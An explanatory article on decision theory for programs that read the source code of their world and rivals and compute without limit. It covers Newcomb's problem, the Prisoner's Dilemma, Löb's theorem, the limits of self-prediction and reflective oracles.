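# Decision problems for programs that read all the source code and compute without limit

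## What is the setting, and what does unlimited knowledge settle at once?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions, given its beliefs and values. Most of it deals with ignorance about the world, such as a gambler not knowing the next card or a doctor not knowing which disease a patient has. One small branch removes that ignorance. The world is a computer program without randomness, and the agent is a smaller program running inside it. The agent can read the source code of both and has unlimited computing time. Many decision problems then become trivial, but others stay hard because the agent's own choice is among the facts it would have to work out.

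### A world that calls its agent

The usual formulation comes from Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It consists of two functions that take no input. The agent program, `agent()`, returns a whole number that stands for an action. The world program, `world()`, calls `agent()` somewhere in its body and returns a number, the agent's payoff. Both are deterministic, so each always returns the same value. The task is to write an `agent()` that makes `world()` return as high a number as possible, for many different worlds and without knowing which one it will face.

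Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A player faces two boxes and may take either the closed box alone or both. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if a very accurate predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the player to take both. The predictor (an honest alien named Omega in the LessWrong primer *Decision Theories*) has already filled the boxes when the player chooses. With action 1 for "closed box only" and action 2 for "both boxes", the problem fits in a few lines:

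```
def world():
    open_box = 1000
    closed_box = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return closed_box + (open_box if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The call to `agent()` in the line that fills the closed box is the prediction, and the call in the last line is the choice. The predictor never errs because it runs the agent's own program. An agent gets $1,000,000 if it returns 1 and $1,000 if it returns 2.

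The other standard problem is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The payoffs here are those of Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, with the row player's payoff first:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines a Nash equilibrium as a combination of actions from which no player can gain by switching alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could go from 2 to 3 by defecting. If one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator could go from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is the only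 equilibrium, since switching alone would lower a player's payoff from 1 to 0, even though both players would get 2 if they both cooperated. Some games have no equilibrium in fixed actions. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so the loser could always win by switching. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may choose their actions at random with set probabilities.

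Slepnev's two functions had a precursor in Dai (2009), *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which asked readers to imagine being a decision algorithm with access to its own source code, and to treat the physical universe as a program that runs this algorithm as a subroutine. The proposal, later named updateless decision theory, left one component unspecified, a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would supply beliefs about the likely consequences of each output. Slepnev replaced it with an explicit search for proofs, which removed the last uncertainty from the set-up. A few weeks later, Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, pointed out that the resulting control problem is odd. Controlling something normally means setting a variable on which the outcome depends, and `world()` has no such variable. Replacing each call to `agent()` with that function's code would produce a single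 program without inputs, whose code alone determines its output.

Game theorists came close to the same idea much earlier. In the 1980s Ken Binmore suggested modelling players as Turing machines (idealised computers) that exchange their code numbers before play, as Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) recount in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Binmore still considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational.

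### How a program can contain its own source

This set-up seems to lead to a regress. The world's source code includes the agent's. If the agent contains the world's source code, it also contains its own, which in turn contains the world's, and so on.

Programmers have a trick that stops the regress, and they call a program that uses it to print its own text a quine. This one is in Python:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
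```

The line consists of a template stored as data and an instruction that inserts the template into itself and prints the result. The template is used both as the text to print and as the filling for a gap in that text, so the output is the line itself, character for character. An agent can do the same on a larger scale by storing a description of the rest of the world with a gap where the agent belongs, rebuilding its own text by the quine trick, and putting that text into the gap.

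The general fact behind this is Stephen Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* states and proves. In its most useful form, the theorem is that for every program *f* that takes a source code *x* and some further data *y*, there is a program *n* that behaves on *y* exactly as *f* does on (*n*, *y*). A programmer can therefore write *f* as though it will be given its own source code, and the theorem guarantees a version that works without being given it.

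The proof uses s(*p*, *x*), the program made by mechanically editing *p* to fix its first input at *x*. Let *e* be a program that, on inputs *x* and *y*, computes *f*(s(*x*, *x*), *y*), and let *n* be s(*e*, *e*). Running *n* on *y* is the same as running *e* on (*e*, *y*), which gives *f*(s(*e*, *e*), *y*) = *f*(*n*, *y*). The counterpart in arithmetic is the diagonal lemma, which produces sentences that refer to themselves. Barasz and colleagues call both techniques "quining".

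### Three meanings of "unlimited computation"

That computing time is free can mean three things, and they differ enormously in strength.

The weakest sense of unlimited computation allows any finite calculation, however long. Computability theory already follows this convention. Mundici and Sieg (1998) note in *Computability theory* that the field's notions put no limit on the time or space a calculation uses. One calculation this allows is a search for proofs up to a fixed length. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, retells an observation from a letter Kurt Gödel wrote in 1956, that a computer could find out whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols by checking all 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* bits. With *n* at 1,000, the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before the search ended, but the search is still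 allowed in this setting because it is finite.

A stronger assumption is proof search without a length limit. The agent goes through all proofs, shortest first, until it finds the one it needs. It will find the proof if one exists, but otherwise the search runs forever and the agent can never conclude that there is no proof. An agent whose action depends on such a search may therefore never return anything, in which case `world()` doesn't either.

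No cleverer search can fix this in general, because a method that always answered would also solve the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program solves it. Suppose some program *h* did. Then one could write a program *g* that runs *h* on *g*'s own source, loops forever if *h*'s output is "stops", and stops if the output is "loops", so *h* would be wrong about *g* in either case.

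The strongest assumption gives the agent a halting oracle, an imagined device that determines in a single step whether any ordinary program stops. Turing introduced machines with oracles in 1939. The agent can also use the oracle to find out whether any given statement has a proof. It writes a program that searches for a proof and stops on finding one, then asks the oracle whether that program stops.

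A halting oracle can determine whether a program stops on a given input, but it cannot always determine whether the program stops on every possible input. It also does not cover programs that consult the oracle. Arbital's *Hypercomputer*, an entry in an online reference work, calls the ordinary device a level-1 oracle and notes that questions about programs equipped with it require a level-2 oracle. An agent that consults a halting oracle is such a program, so its own oracle cannot reliably predict it. Nobody expects to build any of these machines. According to Arbital, theorists use them to stipulate cleanly who can predict whom. For example, one agent might be able to compute directly what another will do, while the other can only prove things about the first.

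### What becomes easy

Perfect chess needs only the weakest of these assumptions. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes how a machine could play it. Every game is finite because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw. A machine can therefore list every line of play to its end, mark the final positions as won, drawn or lost, and work backwards to the present one. Shannon estimated that there are about 10<sup>120</sup> variations, assuming some thirty legal moves per position and forty moves per side. At one variation per microsecond, the first move would take over 10<sup>90</sup> years, but this doesn't matter if computation is unlimited. Shannon imagined two players of unlimited intellect drawing colours and looking at the board, after which one of them resigns or they agree to a draw.

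Shannon also gave an example in which a short argument replaces the whole search. If players could pass instead of moving, White could always get at least a draw. White plays a winning first move if there is one. Otherwise White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of a position in which White had no winning move. The agents in this literature often reason about programs in this way.

Route planning is easier still. A suitable `world()` looks up the route whose number `agent()` returns, then returns the negative of that route's length. One reader of Slepnev's post used the travelling salesman problem (find the shortest tour through a list of cities) to explain that such tasks are unproblematic because a tour's length doesn't depend on how it was chosen. One procedure works for every world of this kind. The agent makes a copy of `world()` for each possible action, replaces every call to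 `agent()` in that copy with the action, runs all the copies, and returns the action whose copy gave the highest number.

In Newcomb's problem as written above, the recipe compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes only the closed box. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where both players call `agent()`, it compares 2 with 1 and cooperates.

Not everyone accepts those answers, and the disagreement is not about computing power. Causal decision theory, which Soares and Fallenstein describe as the academic standard, evaluates an action by what it causes. Its adherents would replace only the call that stands for the choice and leave the other call as it is, because a choice made now has no effect on an earlier prediction or on a copy in another room. If the copy cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, so causal decision theory recommends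 defecting for every value of *p*. Many decision theorists agree that this is the rational choice. Soares and Fallenstein reply that the two copies cannot act differently, because they are linked logically, though not causally. They grant that someone who could reprogram one copy after the copying should make it defect.

Writing a problem as code thus leaves the old dispute unresolved, now as a question about which calls to replace. But the setting provides a way to compare the answers, because the task was to make `world()` return as much as possible, and it returns more for an agent that replaces all the calls.

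### Where substitution stops working

The recipe depends on being able to find the agent in the text of the world. Nesov's variant of Newcomb's problem takes that away:

```
def world2():
    open_box = 1000
    closed_box = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return closed_box + (open_box if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

Here `agent2()` is a differently written program that always returns the same number as `agent()`. The recipe replaces only the one call to `agent()`. The copy with action 2 then pays $1,000 more, whatever the closed box contains, so an agent following the recipe takes both boxes. But `agent2()` also returns 2, so the closed box is empty and the payoff is $1,000. An agent that returned 1 would have received $1,000,000. Nesov gave a more extreme version in the comments on Slepnev's post, in which both calls are to equivalents of the agent and the agent's own text appears nowhere.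 The recipe then has nothing to replace, and every action gets the same score.

Dai had already distinguished a choice's computational consequences, for programs that call the agent, from its logical consequences, for programs that call something equivalent to the agent. One can trace the computational consequences by following the execution. The logical link may be looser than full equivalence. For example, another program might return only the first bit of the agent's output, or match the agent on only some inputs.

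By a 1953 theorem of Henry Gordon Rice, no program can decide, for arbitrary source code, any non-trivial question about which function that code computes. So no tool can read source code and flag every equivalent of a given program, and the agent has to prove equivalence case by case. Slepnev conceded that his proof-searching agent added little to plain substitution beyond noticing an `agent2()` whenever it could prove that the two programs return the same value.

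A rival that reads the agent's code creates a different problem. Suppose the agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a program that cooperates only if the agent's source is an exact copy of its own. If the recipe replaces just the call to `agent()`, the rival still reads the original source, so its move is the same in both copies of the world and defecting looks better by one point. If the recipe replaces the whole agent with a program that always cooperates or one that always defects, neither program's source matches the rival's, so the rival defects against both, for payoffs of 0 and 1. Yet an agent with the same source as the rival would have earned 2. Comparing constant actions cannot reveal this, because the rival responds to how the agent chooses its move as well as to the move itself.

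Neither case is puzzling from outside, because a programmer can put one agent after another into the world and see which does best. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) remark in *Embedded Agency* that this is possible only because somebody has already divided the universe into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole, which is most of the work. The agent inside starts without that division and must infer from the two texts it has how the payoff depends on what it does.

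### Proof, truth and Löb's theorem

Inference about programs needs a formal system, usually Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers with addition, multiplication and induction. PA can express statements about programs because a number can encode a program's source code or a complete record of its run. If a program stops and returns 7, PA proves that it does, since the record of the run is the evidence.

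A number can also encode a proof, so PA can express statements about its own proofs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse. "PA proves P" is a statement about PA made from outside it, while □P is a sentence of arithmetic that means some number encodes a PA proof of P. If P is "`agent()` returns 1", then □P is the sentence "some number encodes a PA proof that `agent()` returns 1", which can be a step in PA's own proofs.

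A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. An agent that acts on proofs needs soundness. Duclaux and colleagues assume it throughout, so a program that proves something about its opponent can rely on the opponent to behave accordingly. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system may be unsound. For example, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. PA therefore does not prove that PA is consistent, so adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a system that is consistent but unsound.

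The theorem limits what PA can prove about even the simplest programs, such as one whose only instruction is to return 2. PA proves that this program returns 2, and so proves that it does not return 1. But PA cannot prove that there is no PA proof that the program returns 1. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so proving that even one sentence has no PA proof would prove that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do. Barasz and colleagues write PA+1 for PA together with the axiom that PA is consistent, and PA+1 does prove that PA has no proof that the program returns 1.

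Löb's theorem, named after the logician Martin Löb, generalises Gödel's. If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P. The implication □P → P means "if PA can prove P, then P is true". Anyone who believes that PA is sound accepts this for every P, but PA proves it only for those P that it can prove anyway. As Levine notes, Gödel's theorem is the special case in which P is a contradiction.

One proof uses Gödel's theorem. Suppose that PA proves □P → P. Then PA with the added axiom "not P" proves "not □P", meaning that PA has no proof of P. But PA has no proof of P exactly when the new system is consistent, so the new system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is therefore inconsistent, which means that PA proves P.

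A small program shows what the theorem can do:

```
def seeker():
    for proof in all_PA_proofs():      # shortest first
        if proof shows "seeker() returns 1":
            return 1
```

The program returns 1 only if it finds a proof that it returns 1. The search succeeds, though one might expect it to go on forever. Let P be the sentence "`seeker()` returns 1". The source code implies that if a proof of P exists, the program finds it and returns 1. PA can prove this implication, which is □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, so the program finds a proof and returns 1. Barasz and colleagues use the same step to show that programs with different source code can cooperate.

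### How this differs from logical omniscience

Philosophers' formal theories of knowledge usually make a similar-sounding assumption, called logical omniscience, that whoever knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. Philosophers regard this assumption as a defect. Aaronson illustrates its absurdity with chess: a person who had just learned the rules would already know whether White can force a win. Jaakko Hintikka gave the name "the problem of logical omniscience" to the difficulty of avoiding such results and of explaining how people learn anything new by reasoning alone.

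The assumption of unlimited computation deliberately restores much of it. Aaronson cites Robert Stalnaker's example of a person who may easily confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591 but be unable to name the prime factors of 1,591. An agent that can complete any finite calculation can do both tasks equally easily, and the chess question is no harder for it in principle.

But an agent program is not logically omniscient in the philosophers' sense, as Dai said explicitly. Theories of knowledge stipulate that an agent has all the consequences of what it knows, without specifying when or how it derives them. A program has to derive each consequence by some procedure, and a consequence can influence its action only if the program derives it before acting. This difference matters most for the number that `agent()` returns. The source of `agent()` logically implies that number, so a logically omniscient reader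 of the source would know the agent's action before the agent had chosen it. According to Nesov, the agent itself usually cannot infer whether a statement such as "`agent()` returns 1" is true, although it can make the statement true by returning 1.

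## Why can the agent not simply compute what everyone, itself included, will do?

An agent that can read every program and finish any finite calculation could run its rival's program, see which move comes out, and return the best reply. This works against any rival whose program stops without running the agent, but it fails when the rival uses the same method.

### Two programs that run each other

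Take matching pennies, where one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ. With 1 for heads and 0 for tails, each player's plan takes one line:

```
def matcher():
    return mismatcher()

def mismatcher():
    return 1 - matcher()
```

Suppose `matcher()` runs first. Its only line calls `mismatcher()`, which needs the value of `matcher()` before it can subtract anything. `mismatcher()` therefore starts a second run of `matcher()`, which calls `mismatcher()` again, and so on. No call ever returns, so unlimited computing time doesn't help. An agent that tries to learn its own action by running `world()` enters the same loop even without a rival, because `world()` calls `agent()`, which runs `world()` again.

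In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues compare this regress to a scene in *The Princess Bride*. To work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned, Vizzini asks himself what Westley would expect him to think.

A player could end the loop by stopping early. But if the matcher stops after a thousand calls and returns heads, the mismatcher can run the matcher to the end, see heads, and win with tails. Programs that sometimes act at random without simulating the opponent can also end the loop, but they are no longer deterministic. Binmore's *Modeling Rational Players*, published in two parts in 1987 and 1988, made the general point about players who exchange code numbers before the game. A universal Turing machine, which can run any program, can predict an opponent, but it cannot "predict its opponents'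 behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

Matching pennies has a problem besides the loop. One line of code requires the coins to be equal and the other requires them to differ, so no pair of coins satisfies both. Two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma who each return whatever the other returns also loop, but mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both satisfy their code.

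### A program that does the opposite

Running a program is only one way to predict it. A cleverer predictor might work out the answer from the code without getting caught in a loop. An argument like the one about the halting problem shows that this can't always succeed. Let `predict` be any program that takes source code and returns 1 or 0 as its forecast of what that code will return. By Kleene's recursion theorem, one can write a program that uses its own source as follows:

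```
def contrarian():
    return 1 - predict(my_source)
```

If `predict` returns 0 or 1, `contrarian()` returns the other value, so the forecast is wrong. If `predict` never returns, neither does `contrarian()`. So every predictor has at least one program for which it gives a wrong forecast or no forecast. Plain simulation never gives a wrong forecast, but it runs forever on its own contrarian.

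The argument works only if the contrarian can obtain the forecast. Another predictor could run `predict` on the contrarian's source, reverse the answer and be right. But a different contrarian could do the opposite of what that predictor forecasts. An agent can also deliberately contradict predictions about itself, as under the chicken rule, by taking any action that it can prove it will not take.

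Philosophers call a version of this argument the paradox of predictability. Takács traces it to Karl Popper, who in 1950 used Gödel's work to argue that self-prediction is impossible. In 1965 Michael Scriven argued that a person, or a suitable robot, could work out what a predictor would predict and then do something else. He concluded that they could be unpredictable in principle even if physics were deterministic and the predictor had all the data.

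In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven's assumptions about computing speed contradict each other. The predictor needs enough time to finish working out what the person will do, and the person needs enough time to repeat the predictor's work. The conflict remains even with unlimited time, because if each program's run includes a complete run of the other, each run must be longer than the other, which is impossible if both are finite.

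More recently, Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* described a device that acts against any prediction it receives. The predictor is Pierre-Simon Laplace's hypothetical intelligence, which knows the position and momentum of every particle in a deterministic universe. If the intelligence must reveal its prediction to the device, the prediction fails. An observer outside the universe could still predict everything, because nothing inside would react to the predictions. The limit applies to predictors that are part of the world they predict, as the agent program is.

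Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, proved such a limit without assuming anything about physics or computing power. Wolpert's "inference device" consists of two functions of the universe's whole history. One gives the device's setup, such as the question someone puts to it, and the other gives its conclusion, yes or no. The device infers a quantity if, for each possible value, some setup guarantees a correct answer to whether the quantity has that value. Even under this lenient definition, which counts answers that are right by accident, no device can infer its own conclusion. It would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your answer no?", but both "yes" and "no" would be wrong.

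Wolpert also proved that two devices, Alice and Bob, cannot infer each other if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. If they could, Alice would have a setup in which her answer always equals Bob's, and Bob would have one in which his answer always differs from hers, as in matching pennies. Some possible history contains both setups, and in that history the two answers would have to be both equal and different. The proof holds even for devices more powerful than any Turing machine, so extra computing power cannot give both players perfect foresight.

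### What Turing machines cannot work out about games

Anderlini (1990), in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, proved that in games between Turing machines, no machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice, even if the machines receive all the relevant information before they play. In matching pennies, for example, a mismatcher can run the supposedly perfect matcher on the mismatcher's own source and play the opposite of what it returns, which wins whenever the matcher returns anything. This mismatcher is only playing to win, so it can't be excluded as perverse. Anderlini's result also holds when the opponents are all optimising machines.

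Restricting the games and opponents can make rational play possible. *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (Canning, 1992) shows that two players who know each other's algorithms can both act rationally within a natural class of solvable games, provided they face only opponents with rational algorithms, and that the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is possible on many other domains too, but each domain needs its own algorithm, and no algorithm is rational on all of them.

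A player may be unable to compute a best response even when the opponent makes no attempt to predict the player. In *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, Nachbar and Zame (1996) studied games that players repeat forever while valuing later payoffs less. Much earlier work had modelled the players as finite automata, which have a fixed amount of memory. Every automaton has a best response that is also an automaton, although finding it may require a Turing machine. Nachbar and Zame proved that in a large class of games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, some strategies of Turing machines have no best response that a Turing machine can play.

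A simplified guessing game shows how this can happen. The player chooses 0 or 1 in each round, and both choices have the same payoff. The opponent treats the choice in round *n* as a guess about what program number *n* prints, and runs every program a little longer in each round. If program *n* ever prints 0 or 1 and the player guessed the other number, the opponent punishes the player forever. If the program prints neither, both guesses are safe.

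This opponent is an ordinary program, and a player who never guesses wrong escapes punishment. But no program can do that. For any program that plays the game, there is some number *n* such that program *n* works out the player's guess for round *n* and prints the other number. Every computable player therefore suffers a punishment that a perfect guesser would avoid. (In the Prisoner's Dilemma the two moves pay differently, so a proof for that game needs further incentives.)

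One may doubt that anyone would play such a strange strategy. *Discounted Repeated Games Having Computable Strategies with No Computable Best Response* (2022) therefore holds that the result matters only if the strategy is part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each strategy remains a best response after any sequence of moves. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020), which measures payoffs by their long-run average, partly answers the objection. It constructs Nash equilibria in which one player's strategy is computable but has no computable best response, so no program can carry out the other player's equilibrium strategy.

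### Why a halting oracle is not enough

A halting oracle makes the guessing game easy. The player asks the oracle whether program *n* ever stops, runs the program if it does, and guesses what it prints. The trick that defeated ordinary players fails against this one, because an ordinary program cannot consult the oracle and so cannot compute this player's guesses.

In matching pennies, the oracle helps a player only if the rival lacks one. The player asks the oracle whether the rival's program halts, runs it if so, and responds to the result. If both players consult the oracle, its guarantee covers neither of them, because it applies only to programs that don't use the oracle. No program can use the oracle to remove this limit. If a program with access to the oracle could correctly forecast every program with the same access, one of those programs could run the forecaster on its own source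 code and return the opposite, making the forecast wrong.

A player with a level-2 oracle can predict a level-1 player, but two level-2 players can't predict each other. At every level, a player must be above its rival to be sure of predicting it, and two players can't each be above the other.

Perfect guesses exist in the guessing game, but ordinary programs cannot compute them. In matching pennies, whatever definite moves the two players make, one of them would do better by switching, so there is no stable pair of moves that an oracle could report.

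### An oracle that may answer at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, solved this problem by giving up definite answers. Their reflective oracle answers questions about programs that use the same oracle, and it sometimes answers at random. The programs may flip coins too. A query consists of a program *M* that returns 0 or 1 and a fraction *p*. It asks whether *M* returns 1 with probability greater than *p*. An oracle *O* is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

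- If *M*, when run with *O*, returns 1 with probability greater than *p*, then *O*(*M*, *p*) is 1 with certainty.
- If *M*, when run with *O*, returns 1 with probability less than *p*, then *O*(*M*, *p*) is 0 with certainty.

If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may return either number or choose between them with any odds. Each call is independent of the others, even when the query is the same.

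This definition covers programs that stop with probability 1. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a version that covers all programs. The oracle must answer 1 if *M* returns 1 with probability above *p*, and 0 if *M* returns 0 with probability above 1 − *p*. In all other cases the oracle may give either answer, so it can treat runs that never stop as though they had returned a value.

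Let *M* be a contrarian that queries *O*(*M*, 1/2) and returns the opposite. If the oracle answers 1 with probability *q*, then *M* returns 1 with probability 1 − *q*. If 1 − *q* were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, which would make 1 − *q* equal to 0. If 1 − *q* were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, which would make 1 − *q* equal to 1. The only consistent value is therefore *q* = 1/2. *M* then returns 1 with probability 1/2, the case in which the oracle may randomise.

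A different threshold doesn't help the contrarian. If it asks about 0.4, the same reasoning makes the oracle answer 1 with probability 0.6, so *M* returns 1 with probability exactly 0.4. A program can estimate its own probability of returning 1 by asking about one fraction after another, halving the range each time. Wyeth and colleagues explain that it can never establish the exact value this way, which prevents the contradiction.

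One oracle has to satisfy the conditions for all programs at once, and the proof that this is possible uses a fixed-point theorem. The contrarian is a one-dimensional example. A rule takes a supposed value of *q* and gives the values that the definition would then allow. For *q* below 1/2 it gives 1, for *q* above 1/2 it gives 0, and for *q* = 1/2 it gives every number from 0 to 1. The rule's graph runs along the top, drops vertically at 1/2, and continues along the bottom. It crosses the diagonal, where output equals input, at *q* = 1/2. If the oracle could not randomise, the graph would jump from top to bottom without touching the diagonal.

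Fallenstein and colleagues do the same for all programs together. They describe a candidate oracle by two infinite lists of probabilities, one for the oracle answering 1 to each query and one for each program returning 1. Their rule takes such a pair of lists and gives every pair that would be correct if the first pair described how the oracle and programs behave. The rule computes a program's probability of returning 1 from the program's next step. If that step is a coin flip or a call to the oracle, for example, the result is the weighted average of the probabilities for the two ways the program could continue.

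From any starting pair of lists, the rule allows at least one pair, and it also allows every mixture of the pairs it allows from that start. The rule's graph is closed, meaning that it contains its own boundary. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees that there is a pair the rule allows when it starts from that pair. The list of answers in this pair is a reflective oracle.

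This proof doesn't show how to find a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues gave a procedure that approaches one step by step. It assigns rounded probabilities to the first *k* queries and checks them by running the programs for *k* steps. It then moves on to more queries and finer rounding, going back whenever it reaches a dead end. The answers converge, but we can never tell how close they are to their limit. An object that a program can approach in this way is called limit-computable.

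The same paper shows that a reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that use it but cannot in general serve as a halting oracle. Suppose one program could use any reflective oracle to decide which programs halt. With the limit-computable oracle, a contrarian could then calculate the answer about itself instead of asking for it, and do the opposite with certainty, which no reflective oracle permits.

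### Matching pennies with a reflective oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues' agents choose between actions 0 and 1 with a single query. Let *u*(1) and *u*(0) be the expected payoffs of the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1, given the rival's program. The agent uses a helper program *E* that returns 1 with probability

(*u*(1) − *u*(0) + 1) / 2.

The probability that *E* returns 1 is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle for *O*(*E*, 1/2) and returns the answer. *E* runs the rival's program to produce this probability, but that program stops after one call to the oracle, so there is no loop.

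In matching pennies, suppose the matcher plays heads with probability *a* and the mismatcher plays heads with probability *b*. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. For the matcher, heads is worth *b* and tails 1 − *b*, so the matcher's helper returns 1 with probability (*b* − (1 − *b*) + 1)/2, which is *b*. For the mismatcher, heads is worth 1 − *a* and tails *a*, so the mismatcher's helper returns 1 with probability 1 − *a*.

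Suppose *b* is above 1/2. The oracle then makes the matcher always play heads, so 1 − *a* is 0 and the mismatcher always plays tails, which makes *b* equal to 0. If *b* is below 1/2, the matcher always plays tails and the mismatcher always plays heads, which makes *b* equal to 1. Both cases are contradictions, so *b* is 1/2. If *a* were above or below 1/2, the mismatcher would always play the same side and *b* would be 0 or 1, so *a* is 1/2 as well.

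Each player has the other's source code and knows the exact odds, but not how the other's call to the oracle will turn out. Knowing the odds gives neither player an advantage, because heads and tails are equally good against a fair coin.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that, in general, the probabilities with which such agents act form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets its conditions for their queries. Conversely, they built games whose equilibria yield reflective answers to a finite set of queries. If the set has *n* queries, and the programs they concern each call the oracle at most *B* times and only with queries from the set, the game has *n*(2*B* + 1) players. Some of them play variants of matching pennies that force other players to copy the right probabilities.

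### Learning to predict equally powerful players

Reflective oracles also help players who don't know each other's programs and have to learn from experience. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied infinitely repeated games in which each player does what is best given its beliefs. They proved that if those beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, the players come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no one could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies.

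The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best strategies for players who spread their beliefs over that set. Small sets with this property exist. One example, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, is the set of all strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, one of them is a best reply. But Leike and colleagues note that this is no longer true if the set also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's previous move.

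Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, pointed out an obstacle to cautious, optimising players learning to predict one another in general, and several impossibility theorems followed. A player who learns about a set of programs and responds optimally usually needs more computational power than any program in the set, just as each level of halting oracle is more powerful than the levels below it.

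Leike and colleagues solved the problem by using the set of strategies that programs can compute with a shared reflective oracle. This set contains every computable strategy. It also contains a weighted average over the whole set, because the oracle fills in answers for programs that never stop. It contains the best replies too, since a player can ask the oracle which action is worth more, and the answer is random only when the actions tie and both are best.

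Players who must also learn the rules of the game can still go wrong. A player may begin with a strong belief that departing from some policy means zero payoff forever, and so never test that belief. In Leike and colleagues' example, a matcher repeats heads, heads, tails while a mismatcher always plays heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and the mismatcher one third. Both could do better, but such beliefs keep them from trying anything else.

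Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The player picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its current probability, acts for a while as though it were true, and then picks again. If all players do this in any computable game, the probability that each is playing close to a best reply tends to 1.

The 2025 paper by Wyeth and colleagues found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved the result for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting. It supplied a proof, showed that the strategies can all be limit-computable, and explained why the impossibility theorems don't apply. Nachbar's theorem needs a condition called purity. Roughly, for every randomising strategy in the set, the set must also contain a deterministic one that uses only moves the randomising strategy plays with at least some minimum probability. The oracle strategies violate this condition because they include a contrarian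 that does the opposite of program *t* in round *t*, so every deterministic strategy conflicts with it in at least one round.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved another theorem, in which small random amounts disturb the payoffs. Exact ties then almost never occur, so rational players have no reason to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set of strategies is countable and so cannot accommodate arbitrary real-valued disturbances. The oracle is also free in how it treats programs that never stop, which lets it make the expected payoffs exactly equal.

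The paper applies the same method to self-prediction by constructing an agent that is uncertain even about its own strategy. The agent forecasts its later actions with a weighted average over all the oracle strategies, including the one it actually follows, and uses that forecast to choose its present action.

### Many oracles, many equilibria

We can know that players will reach an equilibrium without knowing which one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that two players who use Thompson sampling may not end up cooperating in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their initial beliefs and on chance.

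When the players know each other's programs, the choice of oracle can determine the outcome. Suppose two drivers each choose a side of the road, and both get 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. The calculation used for matching pennies gives three consistent solutions here: both drivers always go left, both always go right, or each chooses at random with equal odds. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that every Nash equilibrium of such a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. The source code of the drivers and the world is the same in all three cases, so someone who had read all of it still would not know which solution the drivers will follow.

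More than one oracle can also be consistent for a single program. Suppose *M* queries *O*(*M*, 1/2) and returns the answer. An oracle can consistently answer this query with always 1, always 0, or each half the time. The program `seeker()` similarly returns 1 only if it finds a proof that it will, but Löb's theorem leaves it only one possible result.

The players must also share an oracle. If one driver's oracle always answers "left" and the other's always answers "right", each oracle may be consistent on its own, but the drivers will crash. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify this assumption for separate people, though they suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture. The assumption is easier to defend for one agent that predicts itself.

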